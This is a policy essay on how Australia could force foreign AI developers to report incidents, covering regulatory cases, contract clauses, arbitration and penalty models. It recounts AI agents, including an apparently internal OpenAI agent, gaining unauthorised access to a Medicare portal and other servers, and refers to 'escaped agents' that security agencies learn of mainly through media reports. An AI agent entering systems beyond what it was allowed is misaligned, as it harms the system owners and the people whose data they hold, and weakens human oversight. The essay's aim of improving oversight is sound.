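Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, spent three years enforcing a duty on X, the American social media company, to supply information. On 22 February 2023 it sent a notice to X's predecessor, Twitter Inc., asking how the platform dealt with child sexual exploitation material, with answers due by 29 March. According to Information Age's *X to pay $750,000 over Australian child safety failures*, some answers were inadequate or blank, including those on how quickly Twitter responded to users' reports and what it did to detect livestreamed abuse. Google, which was sent a similar notice, received only a warning.

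In September 2023 eSafety gave X an infringement notice for A$610,500. X did not pay, and challenged both the notice and the demand for information behind it in court. It mainly argued that nobody had to answer the demand because Twitter Inc. had merged into X Corp. in March 2023 and no longer existed. Justice Michael Wheelahan rejected this in October 2024. eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* reports that three appeal judges rejected every ground of X's appeal in July 2025.

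X then admitted the breach. On 21 May 2026, in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, Justice Wheelahan imposed a penalty of A$650,000, which both sides had agreed was appropriate. X also had to pay A$100,000 of the regulator's costs within 45 days, according to the Associated Press's *Australian judge fines X $465,000 for online safety breach* (2026).

The case shows that an Australian court can hold an American company to a duty to answer questions. No American court had to help, because X kept doing business in Australia, sent lawyers to the hearings and agreed to the penalty. But the process was far too slow for an emergency. X's lawyer pointed out that eSafety alleged no breach after 5 May 2023, so a failure of about five weeks led to three years of litigation. By refusing the infringement notice, X delayed payment by more than two and a half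 years and owed only A$39,500 more, before legal costs.

In light of the merger argument, drafters could easily state in the statute that duties pass to a successor company. AI developers restructure often, and an outdated company name on a notice should not lead to a court case.

The X case is limited as a precedent because eSafety had written the questions and so knew which answers were missing. A regulator has no such way to tell that a developer has failed to report a break-in. The Australian regulator would need a power to question developers regularly, for example about whether any of their agents had gained unauthorised access to an Australian system in the past three months. If a developer falsely answered "no" and the incident later came to light, the regulator could prove a breach.

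The regulator had much less success when it tried to get X to remove content. In April 2024, after a man stabbed a bishop in a Sydney church, eSafety ordered X to take down 65 posts showing the attack. X hid them from users in Australia but left them visible elsewhere, so Australians could still reach them through a virtual private network. eSafety wanted them removed worldwide. In May, Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend a temporary order to that effect, partly because the order would have decided what people in other countries could see. He expected those countries to ignore or disparage such an order. eSafety dropped the case the following month.

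A duty to tell Australian officials about an Australian server does not have this problem, because it changes nothing for anyone in Texas or Japan. eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice* quotes Wheelahan calling reporting requirements "an essential aspect" of enforcing online safety rules. A regulator depends even more on reports when overseeing an AI developer, because it cannot see the developer's internal runs the way it can see a post it wants removed.

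X still objects more broadly to Australian regulation. iTnews' *Musk's X says Australia social media ban crackdown undermines international law* reports its complaint about the enforcement of a different law, the ban on social media accounts for children under 16. eSafety is also suing Telegram, a messaging company based in Dubai, for allegedly failing to detect and remove terrorist videos. AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner takes Telegram to court over pro-terror material* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at A$54.6 million. If eSafety wins, the case may show how much a court can collect from a company with many users but apparently little property in Australia.

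### Clearview and 4chan

The Australian and British privacy regulators began investigating Clearview together in July 2020, but each had to act under its own law. In 2021 the Australian regulator found that Clearview had collected images of Australians' faces without consent. It ordered the company to stop and to delete the images it had within 90 days, but did not fine it. Clearview appealed, lost its argument that it did not do business in Australia, and abandoned the case in August 2023. A year later the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, announced that she would take no further action, although there was no public proof that Clearview had deleted the images.

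Britain's data regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. Clearview had no British office and by then no British customers. In October 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security bodies, whose activities it considered outside the reach of British data law. In October 2025 a higher tribunal held that the law did apply, because Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal, and the regulator had still not collected any money.

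The British ruling helps a host country that wants to base jurisdiction on effects within its territory, since it applied a national law to a company with no office or customers in Britain. But Clearview shows how little a host country may gain from winning on jurisdiction. An order to delete data is especially hard to check from abroad, because somebody would have to inspect the company's servers. It is easier to check whether a company has answered a direct question, though not whether the answer is true.

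4chan is an American message board known for anonymous and often extreme posts. In 2025 Ofcom asked it for its assessment of the risk of illegal content and its worldwide revenue. 4chan did not supply them. In October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, so the most it could owe for this failure was £26,000. 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay. The company had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that British demands on an American website violated its constitutional right to free speech. In March 2026 Ofcom reportedly imposed further fines of £520,000, mostly because the site had no age checks, and 4chan's lawyer dismissed these too.

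Ofcom's first fine, against 4chan, was small and, as in eSafety's case against X, concerned only a failure to supply information. 4chan still refused to pay, because it had no staff or property in Britain and little to lose there. The type of duty therefore matters less than what the company has at stake in the country. A duty to supply information raises fewer legal and diplomatic difficulties than a duty to remove content, but the regulator still needs a way to collect fines for breaching it.

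Frontier developers are much closer to X's position than to 4chan's, because they sell subscriptions and business contracts in most rich countries and want governments as customers. A small laboratory with a capable model and no foreign sales would be harder to bind, as would someone running a downloaded model from a rented server. Ofcom's experience with 4chan is a fair guide to what an Australian fine would achieve in either case.

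### The EU's reach and Britain's gap

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether or not it has an office in Europe. It also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems if the system's output is used in the EU. The duty to report serious incidents applies only to providers that have placed a model on the EU market, even if the second rule covers an agent from California that breaks into a German server. The duty would therefore not apply to a European equivalent of the last of the four developers in the table.

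Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds include breaking the Act's substantive rules, denying access for an evaluation and failing to answer a request for information. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, so failing to answer the Commission could cost a large developer far more than X's penalty in Australia.

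Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider or gone beyond requests for information and the Hugging Face investigation. It would have the same trouble as Australia collecting a fine in California, but it can collect from companies' European subsidiaries and restrict their models in a market of about 450 million people.

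Britain has no comparable law. On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including no mandatory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Without that power, an official who learned of a dangerous agent would mostly have to ask the company to stop it. The committee wants a bill in the next session of parliament and a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law, that regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and suspend services.

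The committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models and describes them as outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach". This conflates the three legal questions of whether Britain can make rules for a foreign company, decide cases against it and enforce the decisions. Britain made rules for foreign websites in the Online Safety Act, and its regulators have decided cases against 4chan and Clearview. It could do the same for OpenAI, which has a large office in London, but has so far chosen not to make the rule. The difficulty of enforcing a rule against companies without British assets is a poor reason to exempt companies that have them.

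### Trade retaliation

The American government may treat foreign regulation of its AI companies as a trade barrier. In 2026 Australia passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services, including AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harm to users. Fines can reach the greater of 5% of global turnover and A$109 million, according to The Standard's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*. As the final vote neared, the US ambassador, David Brat, complained of "disproportionate compliance burdens on American companies relative to competitors", Bloomberg's *US criticises Australia social media law as harming free speech* reports. In Europe, the US government is joining Elon Musk's attempt to overturn a €120 million fine on X for breaking transparency rules, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

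Trade pressure can lead a host country to drop a law that binds foreign companies. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due.

Incident reporting should be easier to defend than a tax or a rule about speech, because it normally takes no revenue from the company and does not restrict what anyone may publish. Brat argued against the online safety law partly on the grounds that vague definitions of harm would push platforms to censor lawful speech, a concern that does not apply to a duty to report a break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic have also welcomed mandatory reporting, so their government would be opposing a rule they publicly accept.

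The complaint about competitors deserves more attention, because a threshold based on the most capable models will catch mainly American companies. If the statute also names Chinese developers but the regulator can't collect from them, only the Americans will pay. Australia can write the same duties for everyone and bar any company that ignores them from the market, but it should expect the burden to remain uneven in practice.

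EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) notes that nobody has published an estimate of what the government's plan would cost companies. An estimate that separated the cost of incident notices, which are cheap, from the cost of audits and continuous log review would help Australia answer the trade objection.

### Withdrawal, conflicting duties and small markets

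A developer might leave Australia instead of complying. In August 2023 Meta stopped showing news to Canadians to avoid paying publishers under a new law. OpenAI, however, returned to Italy after withdrawing ChatGPT when the country's privacy regulator acted against it in March 2023. It restored the service after about four weeks, with new privacy notices and an age check. Filing an occasional incident report is a far smaller demand than paying for news, so it seems unlikely to drive a developer out of a rich market.

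Australia can also lose access to advanced models without regulating anything. According to the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the parliamentary inquiry, American export controls limited the most advanced models to US nationals in June 2026, which briefly cut off Australian researchers and companies. The Academy uses this to argue for more computing capacity at home. The episode also weakens the case for leaving developers alone, since light regulation did not protect Australia's access. If a developer does leave, its AI agents can still reach Australian servers, which is another reason to include the link based on effects.

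Company lawyers worry about conflicting duties. A company can handle different reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one, but it cannot obey both laws if one country forbids what another requires. For example, American investigators might order a developer to keep an incident secret while Australian law requires it to report within 72 hours. The statute could then let the company withhold the forbidden details, as long as it reports everything else and identifies the foreign law that applies.

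Australia should not accept every foreign law as an excuse for withholding information. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over evidence did not stop American courts from ordering a French aircraft maker to produce it. Australia could apply the same approach, in which a court considers how important the information is and how seriously the two countries' laws conflict.

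The final objection is that Australia, with about 28 million people, is too small to dictate terms to companies of this size. This is true of expensive or unusual demands, but it matters less if Australia asks for something developers already do elsewhere. A company that has signed the EU's code of practice must already have staff who can write a first incident report within days, and sending a similar report to Canberra adds little work. According to Piper Alderman, the Australian committee recommends aligning with international standards where appropriate.

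If Australia copied California's current definition of a critical safety incident, its rule would not cover the Medicare entry. It could instead copy the European timetable and report form, but make unauthorised access the trigger for reporting. California's standard may improve if the state adopts the experts' November recommendations, which, according to Random Lengths News, would expand reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California can enforce such an order against OpenAI directly, so Australia has an interest in persuading it to count break-ins abroad as reportable incidents and to share the reports.

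Several countries could also act together. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. One aim in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* is that developers should be "quick to report incidents". This is a prime minister's proposal, and because an agreement would need both American and Chinese consent, it is likely to be vague about deadlines and penalties.

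A smaller group could be more precise. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, for example, could adopt the same trigger and the same short form, and agree to bar any developer that ignores one member's regulator from releasing new models in any member country. They could also promise to enforce each other's fines, as Australia and New Zealand already do, so that a company with an office in London but none in Sydney could not avoid an Australian penalty. The Clearview case shows why sharing an investigation is not enough, because the two regulators that investigated together each had to enforce the result alone.

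## Contracts, licences and approvals as a source of duties

Californian courts refuse to collect foreign fines, but they routinely enforce contracts against Californian companies. A host government can therefore negotiate the four duties into contracts instead of imposing them by law. This may also be quicker, because an agency can add a clause to its next contract without waiting for parliament to legislate.

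| The government acts as | Who owes the duty | What the duty can cover | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer of AI services | Whoever signs the contract | Almost anything the parties agree, including models the government does not buy | Damages, an agreed sum, a court order or termination |
| Authority that approves a data centre or local training | The holder of the approval, who may be the developer's landlord | Matters connected with the purpose of the approval | Fines, or suspension or loss of the approval |
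| Party to a memorandum of understanding | Usually nobody, in law | Shared intentions | A complaint |

### What the memoranda promise

On 1 April 2026, Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. It covers research, skills, economic data and "technical exchanges" with the AI Safety Institute about the capabilities and risks of AI (Australian Government, 2026). It does not mention incidents, logs or emergency contacts. Officials could ask about a break-in during a technical exchange, but Anthropic could decline to answer because the memorandum "is not intended to have legal effect".

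Anthropic signed the first memorandum of understanding with the Australian Government under the National AI Plan, and Microsoft signed the second, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government signs AI MOU with Microsoft* (2026). The government does not appear to have one with OpenAI. It calls such arrangements "high-level" and "non-legally-binding".

OpenAI does have an agreement with the state of South Australia. Godde, in *Premier pens deal with ChatGPT developer on US trip*, reports that Premier Peter Malinauskas signed a memorandum with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They signed it in August, the same month OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare entry. Even a binding promise to South Australia would have given the federal government no rights. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* provides for sharing information about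 security risks, but it is also voluntary.

These documents could still help with practical arrangements, such as exchanging telephone numbers or agreeing on a form for incident notices. Anthropic's memorandum allows separate arrangements, so the parties could add a short binding agreement on incidents. If the government had nothing to pay for, Anthropic could sign a deed, a formal document that binds the signatory under Australian law without any payment in return.

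### What Australia buys

OpenAI won its first Australian government contract in June 2025, a one-year deal with the Treasury worth A$50,000, according to Startup Daily's *OpenAI just won a 2nd Australian government contract* (2025). The second contract was also small, and OpenAI was the only bidder. OpenAI's review of its old logs costs more than US$500,000 a day, so the Treasury contract would have covered less than two hours. Government spending has probably grown since, but no developer will give access to its laboratory records to keep a customer of that size.

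The government has more leverage when it buys as one customer. According to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which negotiates the government's deals with large software suppliers, a review of those deals found that buying this way led to better prices and stronger legal protections. The agency also keeps a "ClauseBank" of ready-made contract terms, including some on AI, but Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* describes the AI clauses as optional. An incident clause should be compulsory in contracts with frontier developers, because an official buying a few dozen licences has too little leverage to negotiate one.

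Agencies may also buy access to a developer's model from another company, such as Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service. The agency's contract is then with Microsoft, and OpenAI owes the agency nothing unless Microsoft has to obtain the same promises from OpenAI.

### The American defence clause

The US Department of Defense already has a clause that passes duties down a chain of suppliers. It belongs to the department's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), and its full title is *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). It applies to contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information. A contractor that discovers a cyber incident must:

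1. look for signs that the intruder compromised defence information, both on the affected machines and on others in its network that the intruder may have reached;
2. report the incident through a government website within 72 hours of discovery, using an approved digital certificate that proves who is reporting;
3. send any malicious software it isolates to the department's Cyber Crime Center, and not to the official who manages the contract;
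4. preserve images (complete copies) of all the systems it knows were affected, together with relevant monitoring data and recorded network traffic, for at least 90 days after the report;
5. give the department, on request, access to any further information or equipment that it needs for a forensic analysis.

The 90 days are meant to give the department time to request the copies or decline them. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare entry under such a rule on 15 August, it could have deleted its copies on 13 November, ten days before Gallagher tabled the official correspondence in parliament. An Australian clause should require the developer to keep the evidence until the government permits its deletion.

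The contractor must include the same clause, unaltered, in subcontracts that involve either the protected information or support that the military considers critical, a requirement known as flow-down. A subcontractor reports directly to the department and gives the main contractor only the report number, so the main contractor cannot delay or soften the report. If the contractor stores defence information with an outside cloud company, it must ensure that company also follows the rules on reporting, preservation and forensic access.

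The clause applies whether or not personal data is involved. It defines a cyber incident as actions through computer networks that compromise a system or have an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on it. But the contractor only has to report an incident that affects its own systems for defence work, the information in them or its ability to provide critical support. The clause was written for contractors that are attacked. In June, OpenAI's agent attacked someone else, so an Australian clause with the same terms would not have required a report.

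Copying the exemptions would also be a problem, because *Subpart 204.73*, which sets out when officials should use the clause, leaves out contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf items. An Australian version of that exemption might exclude an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, which is the way many agencies deal with a frontier developer.

The clause sets no penalty for late reports, but the department can use ordinary contract remedies. A contractor that knowingly claims payment while hiding a serious breach also risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its loss. In May 2025 the defence company Raytheon and a firm that had bought part of its business agreed to pay US$8.4 million to settle allegations under the Act about weak security controls rather than a late report. Australia has no direct equivalent of the Act.

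In October 2023, US regulators proposed a broader rule for both civilian and defence contracts. Contractors would have to report a security incident within eight hours, provide updates every 72 hours, keep relevant data for 18 months, and give investigators access to their systems and staff. The rule would cover off-the-shelf products, but it would probably exclude an experimental model inside a laboratory because it concerns products and services that contractors supply to the government. The regulators had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025, so a government can borrow the wording but would need to check the Federal Register before citing it as American law.

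### Data centres and local training

Data centres give a host country a different kind of leverage, because the buildings and computers are on its territory. In October OpenAI and Anthropic were both waiting for clearance for large Australian data centres, The Straits Times reported. Other companies planned to build the centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic would be the main buyers of computing power. For example, OpenAI intends to be "an initial offtaker", meaning one of the first customers, at a campus planned by the Australian company NEXTDC in western Sydney. A condition in the data centre's approval would therefore bind NEXTDC, which has no control over OpenAI's agents.

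The parliamentary committee's Recommendation 25 proposes a new licence for large data centres and similar facilities to enforce national standards on power, water and location. Piper Alderman points out that the committee has not settled who would need a licence, who would issue it or how it would fit with planning approvals. If large tenants needed one, the government could attach incident duties to OpenAI's own licence. Otherwise, it could forbid the data centre's owner to supply any frontier developer that had not signed an incident agreement with the government. This restriction would work much like flow-down.

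This licence would need legislation. Existing planning approvals are a poor substitute, because under Australian law their conditions must serve a planning purpose and relate to the development. A council can limit the noise from cooling fans, but it would struggle to justify a condition requiring logs from a model in California. Foreign investment approvals are more flexible, because the Treasurer can attach conditions to protect the national interest when a foreign company buys certain land or businesses. The company can face heavy penalties for breaking those conditions. However, a developer that only rents computing power may not need this approval.

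According to Xinhua, the committee also recommended in its October letter that the government let companies train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies an early look at them. UA.News adds that the letter named the Australian Signals Directorate, and the final report kept the idea.

The Directorate's head, Abigail Bradshaw, had made a similar suggestion to the committee. In Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'*, she also says her agency learns about escaped agents "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations". Early access would let her staff test a new model and suggest safety improvements, but it would not tell them what the developer's other models had done. The condition would have to include the four duties and apply to every model the company runs, wherever it trains them. If the company broke the condition, the government could suspend the local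 training, a serious threat to a company in the middle of an expensive run.

All this assumes that developers want to train in Australia. OpenAI says it will not consider doing so until the country's copyright laws change, according to Mediaweek's *OpenAI’s Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026). Federal officials have told the committee that local training is urgent, and a government this eager for the investment will find it hard to add conditions. It could offer copyright reform in exchange for incident reporting, but that would disadvantage writers and musicians.

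### A model clause

The following clause borrows the American deadline and the idea of flow-down, but it starts from incidents that the developer's own models cause. A lawyer would need to turn it into contract language.

1. "The developer" means the company that signs this contract and every other company in its group. The parent company guarantees their promises.
2. "AI system" means any model or agent that the developer trains, tests, uses or sells, including one that it has never released.
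3. An incident happens when an AI system, without permission, enters or interferes with a computer belonging to an Australian government body, or acts on one in some other unauthorised way. It does not matter whether the computer held personal data, whether anyone suffered harm, or whether the AI system has any connection with the service in this contract.
4. The developer must notify the government's duty officer and the affected body within 72 hours after its staff first have reasonable grounds to suspect an incident. If the AI system is still active, the developer must stop it and telephone immediately.
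5. The developer must keep the full log of any internal run that could reach an outside computer for at least 180 days. Once it suspects an incident, it must freeze the relevant logs, model version and staff records until the government releases them in writing.
6. Within three days of a request, the developer must hand over those logs and make available an engineer who understands the run. It need not hand over legal advice or model weights.
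7. The developer must provide a telephone number that someone with the power to stop a run answers day and night. It must also name an executive and a deputy.
8. Every three months a senior officer must state in writing whether the developer knows or suspects that an incident has happened. An independent auditor may check the answer against the developer's records.
9. If the government buys through another company, that company must obtain the developer's signature on these promises.
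10. These promises continue for two years after the contract ends.

The last of these would have mattered in the Medicare case. The Treasury's one-year contract dated from June 2025, so without a renewal it would have expired in about the month the agent entered the portal.

If OpenAI had signed this clause with the federal government, the June entry would have been an incident, even though the model was internal and nobody has found that it reached patient records. The notice would have been due by 15 August, so the email of 10 September would have been 26 days late. It also went to the wrong address. OpenAI would have had to freeze the log by 12 August and keep it until at least 16 December. An engineer would have had to answer questions within three days of a request, which the Signals Directorate could have made in August.

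The clause would not have helped much with the 54 days before OpenAI found the entry. OpenAI's officer could truthfully have said, in a statement covering April to June, that the company knew of no incident. An auditor might have found the run, but only by picking it from an enormous number of others. The government could add the monitoring duty discussed earlier, but this would cost the developer far more than the rest of the clause, and only a very large customer could expect a developer to agree to it.

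### Agencies outside the contract

A contract normally gives rights only to its parties. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a company dealing with several public bodies at once, and a fifth affected agency emerged days later. Most federal departments and agencies are legally part of the Commonwealth of Australia, so a contract that the Treasury signed for the Commonwealth could protect Services Australia even if that agency bought nothing. But the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare is a separate legal body, and the other three agencies belong to the states of New South Wales and Victoria, so none of these four would have its own claim under the Treasury's contract.

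OpenAI could sign a deed poll, a one-sided promise that anyone in a described group can enforce. The group might be every public body in Australia, or even every owner of a computer there. A developer has little reason to promise so much to people who pay it nothing, but it might do so to win a national contract or a data centre approval.

### Damages, fixed sums and court orders

If a developer breaks the clause, the usual remedy is compensation for the resulting loss. After the Medicare entry, that compensation might have been close to nothing. OpenAI's silence left the portal open to other intruders for almost a month, but there is no public evidence that anyone else used the flaw, and the agency would have had to repair it anyway.

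Terminating the contract is a stronger threat, but it may hurt the buyer more than the seller. Losing a $50,000 contract would barely affect OpenAI, while an agency whose staff use ChatGPT every day would have to find and test a replacement. The dependence is greater in security work. Bradshaw told the committee that her agency's access to the most advanced models relies entirely on a digital connection to the United States. The government would do better to withhold part of a payment, or to bar the developer from new contracts until it complies.

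The contract can also fix in advance what the developer owes for each day of delay. At A$20,000 a day, the late Medicare notice would have cost OpenAI A$520,000, and nobody would have had to prove a loss. Australian courts refuse to enforce such a sum if it is out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest. In *Paciocco v ANZ* (2016), the High Court upheld a bank's late payment fees of A$20 and A$35, although a late payment directly cost the bank only a few dollars, because the bank could also count wider costs to its business. A government could also point to the cost of emergency staff and the danger of leaving a server open. A flat A$10 million for every breach would be much harder to defend, because the developer would owe as much for an outdated telephone number as for a month's silence.

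Money is a poor substitute for a missing log, however, so the government may prefer specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires. Courts grant this when compensation would be inadequate. An order to hand over the log of one run by Friday is a good candidate for specific performance, because nobody else can supply the log and a judge can easily tell whether the developer has obeyed. Courts are much more reluctant to order someone to "cooperate fully", because they might have to supervise compliance for months. The model clause therefore names particular records and deadlines.

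Both remedies work only if the government knows about the breach, so the quarterly statement and the audit are for cases where a developer says nothing. Even an honest officer will ask the security team questions before signing the statement.

### Arbitration

Australia could sue OpenAI for breach of contract in California, where the company has its assets. Arbitration is often more attractive, because neither side has to accept the other's courts. It relies on the New York Convention of 1958, which has more than 170 members, including Australia and the United States. It would work as follows:

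1. The contract sends disputes to private arbitrators in a neutral place, such as Singapore.
2. The arbitrators hear both sides and make an award. They can order the developer to pay money or to hand over a log.
3. If the developer does not comply, the Australian government asks an American federal court to confirm the award, normally within three years.
4. The court can refuse only on narrow grounds, for example if the developer had no chance to present its case, the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or the award violates American public policy. The court does not decide the dispute again.
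5. A confirmed award has the force of an American judgment, so the government can use it to seize money or property there.

If an Australian regulator fined OpenAI A$520,000, a Californian court would refuse to collect it. But if OpenAI owed that amount under a contract and arbitrators awarded it, an American court would probably make the company pay. The court could also confirm an order by the arbitrators to hand over a log.

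Arbitration can also be fast. Yahoo's contract with Microsoft required it to move its search advertising in Taiwan and Hong Kong to Microsoft's system. When Yahoo tried to delay the move in 2013, Microsoft went to an emergency arbitrator, who ordered Yahoo to go ahead. A federal judge in New York confirmed the order within weeks of Microsoft's request. A government could use the same procedure to stop a developer from deleting logs. However, an ordinary arbitration takes a year or more, and the hearings are usually private, which is a problem when the public wants to know what happened to a government server. The developer can also bring claims against the government.

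### Where only a statute will do

Contracts can impose duties only on developers that want something from the government. Even then, a large developer can refuse these duties, or accept them and drop them when the contract comes up for renewal. A statute can create a duty even for a developer that sells nothing in Australia, though it may be hard to enforce. Private victims also need a statute, because few have a contract with the company whose agent broke into their systems, and those that do have usually accepted its standard terms.

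Parliament could combine the two approaches with a statute requiring every frontier developer to sign a deed before it sells a new model in Australia. The deed would contain the model clause, the fixed sums and an agreement to arbitrate. The government could then claim an unpaid amount as a debt under the deed and seek to enforce the arbitration award in California. OpenAI would probably argue that a sum it had to accept to enter the market is really a fine, and an American court might agree. That argument would be weaker if the sum covered only the likely cost of a late notice, and it would not help OpenAI much if the government sought only a log.

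## Penalties for silence and protection for those who report

A developer that obeys a duty to notify, whether statutory or contractual, gives the authorities evidence against itself, while one that stays silent may never face consequences. OpenAI's Jason Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. Albanese promised that investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

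Outsiders catch some incidents. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s AI agent couldn’t find the data it wanted*, relaying *The New York Times*, lists four from May and June, including the Medicare entry and an attempt on a digital library at the University of New Mexico. Transluce, an independent AI oversight laboratory, flagged three of the four, and OpenAI confirmed them all. A company that stays silent therefore risks being caught, though the risk is probably small if the only trace is a few lines in the victim's server log.

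### When reporting pays

A simple model shows how the parts of a reporting law affect each other. The figures are invented for illustration.

- *c* is the cost of reporting, such as lawyers, engineers' time and bad press.
- *P* is the penalty for the incident itself.
- *s* is the share of *P* from which the law shields a company that reports.
- *q* is the chance that someone discovers the incident if the company stays silent.
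- *F* is the extra penalty for silence.

A company that reports pays *c* + (1 − *s*)*P*. A silent company pays nothing unless someone discovers the incident, in which case it pays *F* + *P*, so its expected cost is *q*(*F* + *P*). Reporting is cheaper when

*c* + (1 − *s*)*P* < *q*(*F* + *P*).

Suppose reporting an incident costs A$2 million, the penalty for the incident (*P*) is A$10 million and the chance of discovery is 5%. Without a shield, a developer that reports also pays *P*, which brings the cost to A$12 million. Silence has a higher expected cost only if 5% of *F* + *P* exceeds A$12 million, so *F*, the penalty for not reporting, must exceed A$230 million. With a full shield, a developer that reports doesn't pay *P*, so reporting costs A$2 million and *F* must exceed only A$30 million.

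| Chance of discovery | Extra penalty needed with no shield | With a half shield | With a full shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A$230 million | A$130 million | A$30 million |
| 25% | A$38 million | A$18 million | None |
| 50% | A$14 million | A$4 million | None |

When discovery is unlikely, a government needs either enormous fines for silence or generous protection for those who report. Existing fines are far too small. Australian businesses above a certain size must report ransom payments to hackers, and the business guide *Cyber Security Act 2024* gives the maximum penalty for not reporting as 60 penalty units, about A$20,000 at the 2025 rate. A court can order a company to pay up to five times as much, which is still only about A$100,000. Australia's new online safety law sets a maximum fine of 5% of global turnover, which would exceed A$230 million for any company with a turnover above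 A$4.6 billion. But a company will also consider what a court is likely to impose and whether Australia could collect it.

Raising the chance of discovery also greatly reduces the extra penalty needed. At a 25% chance, a law without a shield needs an extra penalty of A$38 million, not much more than a law with a full shield needs at 5%.

The model does not explain why OpenAI sent the email. No Australian law appears to have penalised the entry or silence about it, so the model would predict silence. OpenAI may have worried about its reputation, expected the story to leak or thought that Services Australia ought to know.

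Hiding an incident can damage a company's reputation and lead to large losses. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million users and drivers from Uber, the ride-hailing company. Uber paid them US$100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report flaws, and did not disclose the breach. New management disclosed it a year later. Uber paid American states US$148 million, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of covering up the breach.

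A company is also more likely to be caught if it hides many incidents. If it hides ten break-ins and each has an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is discovered is 40%. With 100 break-ins, it is over 99%. One discovery can also expose the rest, as when the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to search its old runs.

If the full penalty applies as soon as a deadline passes, a company that misses the deadline gains little by reporting a week later and may stay silent. The penalty for late reporting should therefore grow with each day of delay but stay well below the penalty for never reporting.

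The model also assumes that the company knows about the incident, so the penalty has to come with a duty to monitor. And it leaves out the people whom a company's silence endangers. HeadTopics reports that Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. OpenAI knew about the Medicare flaw for 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, which is a good reason to punish silence separately from the break-in.

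### What Australian law already shields

Part 4 of Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 restricts what the government can do with information that a company volunteers to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the federal response to major cyber incidents. To qualify, according to the National Office of Cyber Security's *Limited Use for the National Cyber Security Coordinator* (2026), the company must do business in Australia or be responsible for a critical infrastructure asset, and the incident must affect the company directly or indirectly. The protection still applies if the incident turns out to be minor.

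- The Coordinator may use the information to deal with the incident, brief ministers and help the police find the intruder. He may not use it to help a regulator penalise the company that supplied it.
- Courts and tribunals generally cannot admit the information as evidence against the company. Royal commissions and coroners' inquiries are exceptions.
- Nobody can obtain it through a freedom of information request, and in many cases courts cannot compel the Coordinator's staff to testify about it.

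The company has less protection in criminal matters. The text on the Federal Register of Legislation (2024) allows the Coordinator to use the information to help investigate a crime by the company itself. Prosecutors generally can't use the information as evidence in court, but the police could use it to find their own evidence.

Limited use is "not a 'safe harbour'", according to the factsheet. The company remains liable for what it did, and a regulator can use its own powers to demand the same facts. Private claimants may also obtain the information, because they can still subpoena documents that a court could not admit as evidence against the company, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *Cyber Security Act 2024 compulsory ransom payment reporting and voluntary disclosures*. The law firm also warns that a company may lose legal privilege by volunteering a document, as it can in California,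 although the factsheet is more reassuring about Australian proceedings.

A parallel rule protects information that companies share voluntarily with the Australian Signals Directorate, or that it gathers with their consent, as the Directorate explains in *Limited use obligation is now law* (2024). The statute, in a copy held by the Australian Taxation Office (2024), also covers a cyber incident that "may potentially occur", so it is a useful model for near misses.

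None of this would have protected OpenAI's email, because the company sent it to Services Australia rather than to the Coordinator or the Directorate. Even if it had gone to either of them, protection would have been doubtful, because Parliament wrote the rules mainly for victims of an attack. OpenAI would have had to argue that it was an "impacted entity" in an incident its own model caused.

### Extending the shield to AI incidents

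If parliament makes AI incident reports compulsory, the existing protection for voluntary reports won't cover them. The Coordinator's limited-use rule, for example, doesn't cover information that a company gives the government to meet its reporting duties under the critical infrastructure Act.

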